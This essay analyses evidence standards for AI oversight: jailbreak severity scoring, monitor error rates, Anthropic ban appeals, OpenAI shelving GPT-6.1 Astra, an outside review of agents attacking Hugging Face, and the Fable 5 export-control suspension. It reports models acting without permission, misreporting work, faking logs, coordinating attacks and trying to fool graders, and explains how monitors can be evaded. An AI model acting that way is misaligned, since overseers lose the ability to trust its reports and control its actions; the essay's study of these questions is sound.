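In an experiment published in 2011, James Hunton and Jacob Rose gave an allegation of wrongdoing, either anonymous or signed, to experienced members of company audit committees, who receive such reports. The members found the anonymous version less credible and assigned fewer resources to investigating it. The result is plausible but deserves little weight. Bentley University, where Hunton had taught, concluded in 2014 that he had fabricated the data behind two other papers, and journals later retracted more than thirty of his articles. Readers can discount the experiment on these grounds only because it was published under his name.

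If the pattern is real, it would reinforce itself. A committee that expects little from anonymous reports would spend less time on them and confirm fewer of them. It could then cite the low confirmation rate as evidence that its expectations were right.

### Scoring a jailbreak apart from its author

For jailbreaks, a developer can avoid much of this by judging the technique and ignoring the person who sent it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, proposes a way to do that. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

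- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique makes possible.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many attempts it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

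The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the others measure how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble outside the laboratory. None of them depends on who found the jailbreak. If a pseudonymous account supplies the prompt, an evaluator can try it on twenty different hacking tasks, count the attempts each one takes, give the same tasks to weaker models and search the web for the technique. She can do very little of this with only a screenshot.

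The proposal came out of a dispute over a report whose source was known. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5 and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of the report, it imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic then repeated the work on other models. By its account, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

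Anthropic agreed that the technique worked but disputed how much harm it could do, so the disagreement didn't depend on doubting Amazon's honesty. In the action threshold, the probability that the claim was true (p) was close to 100%, and the dispute was over the loss from not acting (L). If weaker models already give an attacker the same help, leaving the jailbreak open for a few days does little additional harm, and certainty that it works doesn't justify taking the model away from everyone.

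The account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. Other people can check part of it, since several of the comparison models are public, but they would need Amazon's prompts to repeat the exact test. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole and does not establish how serious this jailbreak was.

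The scale is still a draft. Anthropic has not published weights for the four criteria or the scores at which a developer or government should act, though it promises to begin mitigating the most severe class immediately. A technique that takes an expert two hundred attempts but then helps with every kind of attack would score low on ease and high on breadth, and the draft gives no way to compare it with one that works the first time but only on a single task. Developers would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be scoring jailbreaks of their own products. A regulator could avoid this by having an outside laboratory apply the same criteria, provided the laboratory received the prompts.

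The criteria apply only to things a model can be made to do. If an anonymous employee alleges that her company hid a bad test result from a regulator, an evaluator has nothing to score, and an investigator still has to find the document or someone who will confirm the allegation.

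## Evidence from automated monitors inside AI companies

AI companies can't afford to have people read every conversation with their models, so they use automated monitors to flag those that look like violations. The company that runs the monitor usually also decides whether to suspend the user, hold back the model or retrain it.

### How a monitor flags a session

The simplest monitors use hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image and compares it with a list of fingerprints from images that people have already identified as child sexual abuse material. For images that aren't on any list, a company needs a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score how closely new material resembles the forbidden kind. The classifier flags everything that scores above a threshold set by the company.

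According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases between January and June 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown images produced 2,018. A reviewer can check a disputed match by comparing the two images, but has to make a fresh judgement of the image if the dispute is about a classifier's score.

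Companies also use language models as monitors, which take a written policy and a transcript and return a verdict, often with a short explanation. When the monitored model is an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps), the transcript can include every command it ran and its chain of thought, the text it generates while working out what to do. OpenAI monitors all internal work with its GPT-6 Astra model this way. Before staff may use the model, OpenAI also requires an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model acts as its developers intend.

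A good record of a flag includes the time, the account or model version, the passage that triggered the flag, the rule at issue, the score, the monitor's version and what the company did next. The company's response may be less visible than a suspension. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can adjust the model's behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk. These users might notice only that the model refuses more often, and wouldn't know there was a decision to contest.

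### Why companies withhold the design

Companies keep their monitors' workings secret mainly because people could use the details to avoid detection. Some bank customers split their cash deposits once they know that deposits above a certain amount trigger a report. Similarly, someone who knew that a classifier scored each message separately could spread a dangerous request over six messages.

Even the reasons a company gives for a suspension can help an attacker. If someone opens fifty throwaway accounts, tries a different wording on each and receives a detailed explanation every time the company closes one, she'll soon know roughly where the threshold is. An honest user with one account learns much less from the same explanation, but the company can't always tell the two users apart.

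The risk that disclosure would help people evade a monitor is a good reason to withhold the monitoring model's instructions, the classifier's training examples and the exact scores. It's a poor reason to withhold the monitor's overall error rate or the log of a user's own conversation, since she already knows what she typed. An attacker who learns that the monitor wrongly flags one innocent session in a thousand still doesn't know how to write a message that it will miss.

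### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 sessions, and 100 of them contain real violations. The monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent sessions. The company gets 90 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of the flags are right.

This monitor is 900 times as likely to flag a session that contains a violation as one that doesn't, so a flag is far stronger evidence than the laboratory test in the earlier worked example. But the laboratory tested only models that someone had already reported, whereas only one session in 10,000 here contains a violation, so a flagged session has about an 8% chance of containing one. By the action threshold, that is easily enough to justify having someone read the session, but it's a weak basis for closing an account that a business depends on.

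The company could raise the threshold. If the monitor then caught 60 of the violations and wrongly flagged 50 innocent sessions, about 55% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 40 violations instead of 10. Or the company could keep the threshold and add a second check. If a reviewer confirmed 90% of the true flags and mistakenly confirmed 5% of the false ones, 81 true flags and 50 false ones would remain, and about 62% would be right. If the second check were instead a classifier trained on the same examples that repeated 80% of the first one's mistakes, 81 true flags and 800 false ones would remain, so only about 9% of the flags both systems agreed on would be right.

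Several flags on the same account can mislead in the same way. A consultant who tests her clients' networks for weaknesses may ask for similar code every working day. If the classifier wrongly flags that work once, it will probably do so again, and after a month her account will have twenty flags from the same error.

An average error rate can hide this. Suppose 10,000 of the million sessions are legitimate security work or look like it, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the innocent sessions in that group but only 0.05% of innocent sessions elsewhere. The overall rate is still about 0.1%, but half of the false alarms come from 1% of the sessions. If 20 of the 100 violations are also in that group, about 3% of the flags there are correct, compared with about 13% elsewhere.

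A company can easily measure what share of its monitor's flags are right by having people read a random sample of 200. Measuring how many violations the monitor misses is much harder. In the original example, it missed 10 violations among nearly a million unflagged sessions, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of those sessions would probably find none. Companies can plant test violations and count how many the monitor catches, but real offenders may not behave like the test cases.

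### What someone needs to contest a flag

The company holds nearly everything an affected party would need:

- The complete log of the session, which the company has to preserve before its normal deletion date. A request for attack code looks different if the user pasted in a contract to test the target's systems an hour earlier.
- The version of the monitor and the threshold in force at the time. A score of 0.82 triggers a flag at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.85.
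- Error rates measured on similar cases. The consultant needs the rate for security work, because the rate for all users would make the flag look more reliable than it is.
- A rerun of the same version of the monitor on the same log.
- A review by a person, or by a second system that doesn't share the monitor's faults. A reviewer who reads the log before seeing the verdict is less likely to simply agree with it.

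The rerun is useful because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the monitor flags the session in 11 of 20 runs, the original verdict was close to random. If it flags the session in all 20, the company has shown that the monitor is consistent, though it could still be wrong.

When the flag concerns a model's conduct, the developer can also repeat the task with the same version of the model and the same tools. A clean result is only weak evidence that the flag was wrong, because the fault may be rare or the model may behave differently when there are signs that it's being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of such test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this from the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and test results.

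### Account suspensions and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes half-yearly figures on bans and appeals. The latest cover January to June 2026, when it banned 11.4 million accounts, or about 63,000 a day. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the figures for July to December 2024. For July to December 2025, Anthropic gives the number of bans, and No AI Lockout, a users' campaign, reproduces the company's figures for appeals and reversals.

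| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for either increase. It may have faced a surge of fake accounts, made its monitors stricter, or both. A higher success rate for appeals could mean the company made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more carefully.

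Comparisons with earlier years are also uncertain because Anthropic has changed how it describes the grounds for a ban. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which reports 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, mentions only breaches of the company's usage policy. The 2026 version adds breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries.

The 42,000 reversals are less than 0.4% of the bans, but that isn't the error rate, because the company received only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts won't appeal every ban, and an honest user may switch to a competitor instead of appealing. If only one wrongly banned user in five appealed and won, and every reversal corrected a mistake, there would have been 210,000 wrongful bans, or 1.8% of the total. Nobody outside the company can say whether one in five is a reasonable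 guess. The figures also don't separate out the bans that began with an automated flag, although Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company uses both its own detection systems and reports from users.

A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in to the account and filling out a form. The company says its Safeguards team can then investigate why the account was disabled. The same team designs the detection systems, so the reviewer may share the assumptions behind the original flag. Users on individual plans who were banned for breaking the usage policy can still export their data. That can give them their side of the conversation, but to contest the flag they'd also need the score, the threshold and the monitor's record on similar sessions. No AI Lockout calls for every appeal to get a real review and a real reason, though it acknowledges that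 not every lockout follows the same process.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI made a much larger decision based on internal test results. It had planned to put a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

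The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company scrapped the release because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised and didn't describe its work to them accurately enough. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds details from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. The model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had or hadn't done.

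A developer can detect a model's false report of its own work by comparing the report with the log. If the report states that the model ran all the tests but the log contains no such command, the report is false, and a second reader can confirm this without trusting the monitor. Overstepping is harder to judge because it depends on what the user implicitly allowed. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks without giving up early, and Jain told the Journal that it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. A tester with a different view of that balance might have flagged fewer sessions.

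Outsiders could check almost none of this. Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report didn't name them, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. OpenAI never released the model, so outsiders couldn't test a public version themselves. OpenAI's explanation is still fairly believable, because a company has little reason to invent a fault that stops its own product launch. But OpenAI may have had other reasons it didn't mention, and it was under pressure to look careful after a summer of security incidents.

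OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its system card, as thezvi quotes it, reports that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much the replacement improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both.

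Developers also cite low flag counts in a model's favour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many high-severity flags as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The newer model may have behaved better, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. To find out, a reviewer would have to read some of the unflagged tasks from both models.

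### Outside review of the Hugging Face incident

Outsiders saw far more of the evidence after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in supposedly separate environments. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

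The investigators had the board's messages, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those could show how the attackers worked, but not how many agents used the board without attacking anyone. After the investigators noted the gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

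The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and relied on its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. They also couldn't rerun the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, which excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May. The agreed scope also excluded the company's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from chains of thought to thirty. The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

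Some of the logs were unreliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands or outputs that agents had faked. In one, the logged command should have printed "REAL", but the logged output was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had run a different command. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A developer that wants to use a log as evidence therefore has to store it where the model under examination can't change it.

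The investigators also had to use an automated monitor, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, did most of the reading. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make the deception clear. The investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, and it suggested that the first copy had overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out deliberate deception in the analysis, although they found no specific instance of it.

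The investigators' counts also depended on how they defined the conduct. One search found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%. The search for faked commands missed some by the agent that had set up the message board. OpenAI's own cyber classifiers initially interfered with the investigation, because people studying an attack handle much of the same material as people carrying one out. The company then gave the investigators a version of the model without those filters.

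The incident somewhat supports the case for secrecy. Agents inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that a scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task. Hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it, although OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

METR wants fuller investigations that would also trace misconduct to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, while a narrower review can establish the basic facts sooner.

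### Confirming a flag before retraining

When an automated monitor flags a model's conduct, the developer can retrain the model to avoid that conduct. Training on the monitor's flags may instead teach the model to avoid detection.

False flags also make bad training data. If the developer in the base-rate example trained its model on all 1,090 flagged sessions as examples of bad behaviour, about 1,000 of them would be innocent. If half of those came from legitimate security work, the model would learn to refuse security researchers, including those the monitor had never flagged. These researchers would receive no notice of a decision, and a mistaken retraining is harder to reverse than a suspension. Reviewing the 1,090 sessions by hand first would take perhaps a few weeks of staff time and leave about 90 examples worth using.

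The developer should also check that the test behind a verdict was sound. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the method the task requires. An agent that honestly reported that one of these programs couldn't be broken into that way would fail the task, while one that cheated could pass. A developer that trained on those scores without checking the tasks would reward cheating.

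According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to investigate the root cause of the deceptive behaviour before further training. It would then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour, on the same base model. To check whether that worked, OpenAI would need test cases kept out of the training and reviewers who compared the model's reports with the logs.

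## Restricting a model before the evidence has been tested

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had started using it. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that people were already using. This happened three days after their release and about a day after Amazon reported a jailbreak, and the government told Anthropic very little about why.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

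Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems. A week earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). A source told Axios only that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

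On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies had found a workaround in their own testing. Officials had six separate findings if that is correct, but only one if the other companies had just read or heard about Amazon's report.

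Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

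At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

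The order also hurt companies that had no part in the dispute. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to search their sales platforms and coding tools for connections to the models, because some tools adopt the latest model automatically. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5 and asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026).

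Anthropic and the government talked daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, and Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. He allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

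### What officials withheld and what Anthropic knew

Officials knew that Amazon had called them, so it was at most a confidential source for a day or two, not an anonymous one. Over the weekend the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, still described the source only as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, but by Sunday several news outlets had named Amazon.

Officials withheld more about their grounds than about their source. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, but News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says that officials had described the jailbreak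 to the company only orally. But the company had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

Anthropic could therefore answer Amazon's finding, but not anything else officials may have relied on. The five other companies remained confidential sources. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had for this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

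The administration argued that a credible partner had demonstrated a grave flaw and that the company would not address it. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Senior officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort. Amazon's warning is more credible because it has a stake in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the model failed.

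A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic refused to take the model down but offered to repair it, perhaps without knowing exactly what to repair. Anthropic and the government were already at odds over the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, which a judge struck down in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

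Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was relied mainly on its own replication with weaker models. On 12 June it described the finding as a few minor, known flaws, without mentioning that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them. It acknowledged the exploit code on 30 June. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she said that the researchers had tried their technique on known vulnerabilities and on code with planted flaws, and had found nothing new in real software.

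This answers only part of the government's concern. If Amazon tried the technique on easy targets, it is no surprise that weaker models could match the results. Officials feared that the same technique would also unlock Mythos 5's full hacking ability. Testing this would require targets that Mythos 5 can break and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

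CAISI, the government's testing centre, was well placed to run such a test. It tested Fable 5's original safeguards and a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to stop the technique. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI's review came before the department lifted the controls. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, so the order continued to affect programmers after it ended.

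Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a different impression of CAISI's role at a congressional hearing in July. Members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis before the letter, and he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026). If CAISI thought the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic reports, its view was an odd basis for withdrawing the model over a gap in them. CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter, or it may at first have assessed what the model could do without safeguards. Kessler did not tell the hearing what CAISI had found before the letter.

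### How an "is informed" letter works

US export rules normally require a seller to have a licence if it knows that its product is going to a prohibited use. One of these rules, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added this section to carry out an instruction from Congress to control exports to foreign military intelligence.

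Under paragraph (b) of section 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security may inform a company that specific exports need a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of use by, or diversion to, those services. The requirement applies even if the seller doesn't know of any such use or diversion, and it takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, can be confidential. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

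The procedure makes sense for a single shipment. Suppose US intelligence learns that a Chinese laboratory ordering chips is a front for the military. A letter to the manufacturer stops the sale without revealing how the government found out, and the manufacturer loses one order. With the Fable letter, the government used the same procedure to stop access to a product used around the world.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited section 744.22(b) and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It required Anthropic to get a licence to send either model abroad, move it between foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement would last until the bureau revised or withdrew it in another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept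 Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

These terms went far beyond the risk that section 744.22 describes. The section concerns military intelligence bodies in listed countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including a nurse in Canada or an Anthropic engineer on a work visa. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

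Anthropic's formal remedy was to apply for a licence, but the process offered little chance to contest the evidence. An applicant has to provide all it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and Anthropic could hardly describe a use that the government had not explained to it. The bureau also reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so the applicant has to overcome a risk finding whose basis it may not have seen.

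Section 744.22(b) does not require the bureau to attach evidence or to confirm an oral warning in writing by a set time. An older rule on certain chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2011) required officials to follow an oral notice with a written one within two working days. Anthropic got its letter within hours of the 1 pm call, but the letter was not much help because it gave no reasons.

The bureau's power to send the letter is also disputed. Fable 5 users send prompts to a server and get answers back, but the model never leaves the server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote access to software as an export. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled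 technical information. Legion's lawsuit argued that the order exceeded the government's authority, in which case better evidence would not have made the order lawful.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, office of Rep. Liccardo). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the names of the people who did the technical evaluations. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns with the developer, whether officials gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead them to lift the restriction. The members wanted an answer by 26 June and offered to hear it in a classified session.

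Kessler answered a little of this publicly when he testified in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of distributing the model. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He also said that "is informed" letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The Commerce Department therefore issued the Fable letter without a review by outside officials. The Washington Examiner reported that President Trump had approved the decision, but his approval could not replace a technical check.

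### When a suspension may come before a hearing

The main American cases on government action before a hearing concern disability benefits, a racehorse and a bank. They apply the constitutional guarantee of due process, under which the government normally has to give someone notice and a hearing before taking away their property or livelihood. The cases don't show how a court would treat the Fable letter, because judges defer heavily to the government on national security and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the general statute on agency procedure. But they offer a way to judge whether an emergency measure is fair.

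In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits because medical reports suggested that he had recovered. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they could do this before an oral hearing, as long as he could have one later. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the measure affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk;
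- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

Anthropic and its customers both had a large private interest in the Fable case. Eldridge would have received retroactive payments if he had won, but Legion and the other customers could not get back the days they went without Fable 5. The loss was smaller for customers who could switch to another Anthropic model, such as Opus 4.8, which stayed available.

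The second factor counts most heavily against the government. Before Eldridge's payments stopped, officials sent him their provisional conclusion with reasons and let him reply in writing. The agency's procedure also included a summary of the evidence. Its decision depended on routine medical examinations, and jailbreaks will have no equivalent until developers agree on a severity scale. Officials could have added a simple safeguard by sending Anthropic the prompts and asking for a written reply within a few hours. Anthropic claimed that same evening to have checked the reported capability against other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a rough comparison was evidently possible in that time, though officials would have wanted CAISI to verify it.

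The government's interest in preventing cyberattacks can justify acting within hours. Fable 5 had been public since Tuesday, and officials took nearly a day after Amazon's call to send the letter, but one more night might still have mattered if hackers were already using the technique. Urgency does not explain why officials kept the details from Anthropic, the company best placed to block the technique. They could have sent the prompts during the 1 pm call without losing any time. The three factors therefore support acting before a full hearing but not withholding the technical grounds from the company.

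Two later cases deal with what must follow a restriction imposed before a hearing. In 1976, New York racing officials suspended John Barchi, a harness horse trainer, for fifteen days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that officials could act before a hearing because an expert's test result, though not yet challenged, was reliable enough for a temporary measure. But state law set no deadline for starting a hearing and then gave officials up to thirty days to decide. The Court held that this violated due process because a trainer could serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything.

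In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court upheld a suspension with a longer wait. A grand jury had charged James Mallen, the president of a small bank in Iowa, with fraud-related crimes, and the federal agency that insures bank deposits suspended him without a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within thirty days of asking for one, and to a decision within sixty days after that. The Court unanimously found this prompt enough. An independent grand jury had already found probable cause, which gave some assurance that the suspension was not baseless. The Court added that the acceptable delay depends on the harm it causes, the government's reason for it, and how likely the first decision is to be wrong.

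Amazon's report resembles Barchi's drug test because a competent tester produced a result that others could repeat. That may be enough to justify a short suspension, but it is weaker support for a long one, because the dispute was over how dangerous the result was, and no body as independent as a grand jury had reviewed that question before the letter. A developer that received an order based on an unsigned accusation would have an even stronger argument, because the government could not show that anyone competent had tested anything.

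Fable 5 was off for eighteen days, much shorter than the ninety days in *Mallen* but slightly longer than Barchi's suspension, and nobody had set a date for a hearing. The daily talks probably ended the restriction sooner than a formal procedure would have. But the department that imposed the restriction also decided, in those talks, whether Anthropic had done enough to lift it. The department did not have to prove its case to anyone else, and customers had no right to take part. Under the reasoning in *Barchi*, the lack of any deadline for a hearing would be one of the order's clearest weaknesses.

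### The EU's power to order interim measures

The European Commission gained a comparable power in August 2026. Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to order interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose model before opening formal proceedings, including keeping the model off the market altogether. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning the evidence points to a breach unless the provider can rebut it.

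A risk that others would misuse Anthropic's models was enough for Lutnick to act, so he did not have to accuse the company of breaking any law. In the EU, a jailbreak alone shouldn't be enough, since probably every current model can be jailbroken. The Commission would have to connect the jailbreak to one of the provider's duties, such as the duty to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Evidence that a developer had known about a serious bypass for a month and done nothing might establish that connection.

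An unsigned letter from an employee could make that allegation. The Mannesmann ruling held that anonymous evidence cannot prove a breach by itself, but it concerned a final decision with a fine, and a prima facie finding requires less proof. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission could take a model off the market on the letter alone. The Commission would be much safer asking the developer for the relevant records first, which Article 5(2) allows it to do before opening proceedings.

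Article 5(3) sets no end date for the measures and does not mention a prior hearing. General EU law still requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an individual measure that would harm them is taken. The developer can also ask the EU courts to suspend the order. But under Article 8 of the regulation, the developer gets access to the Commission's file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. A model could therefore be off the market for months before its developer sees the documents.

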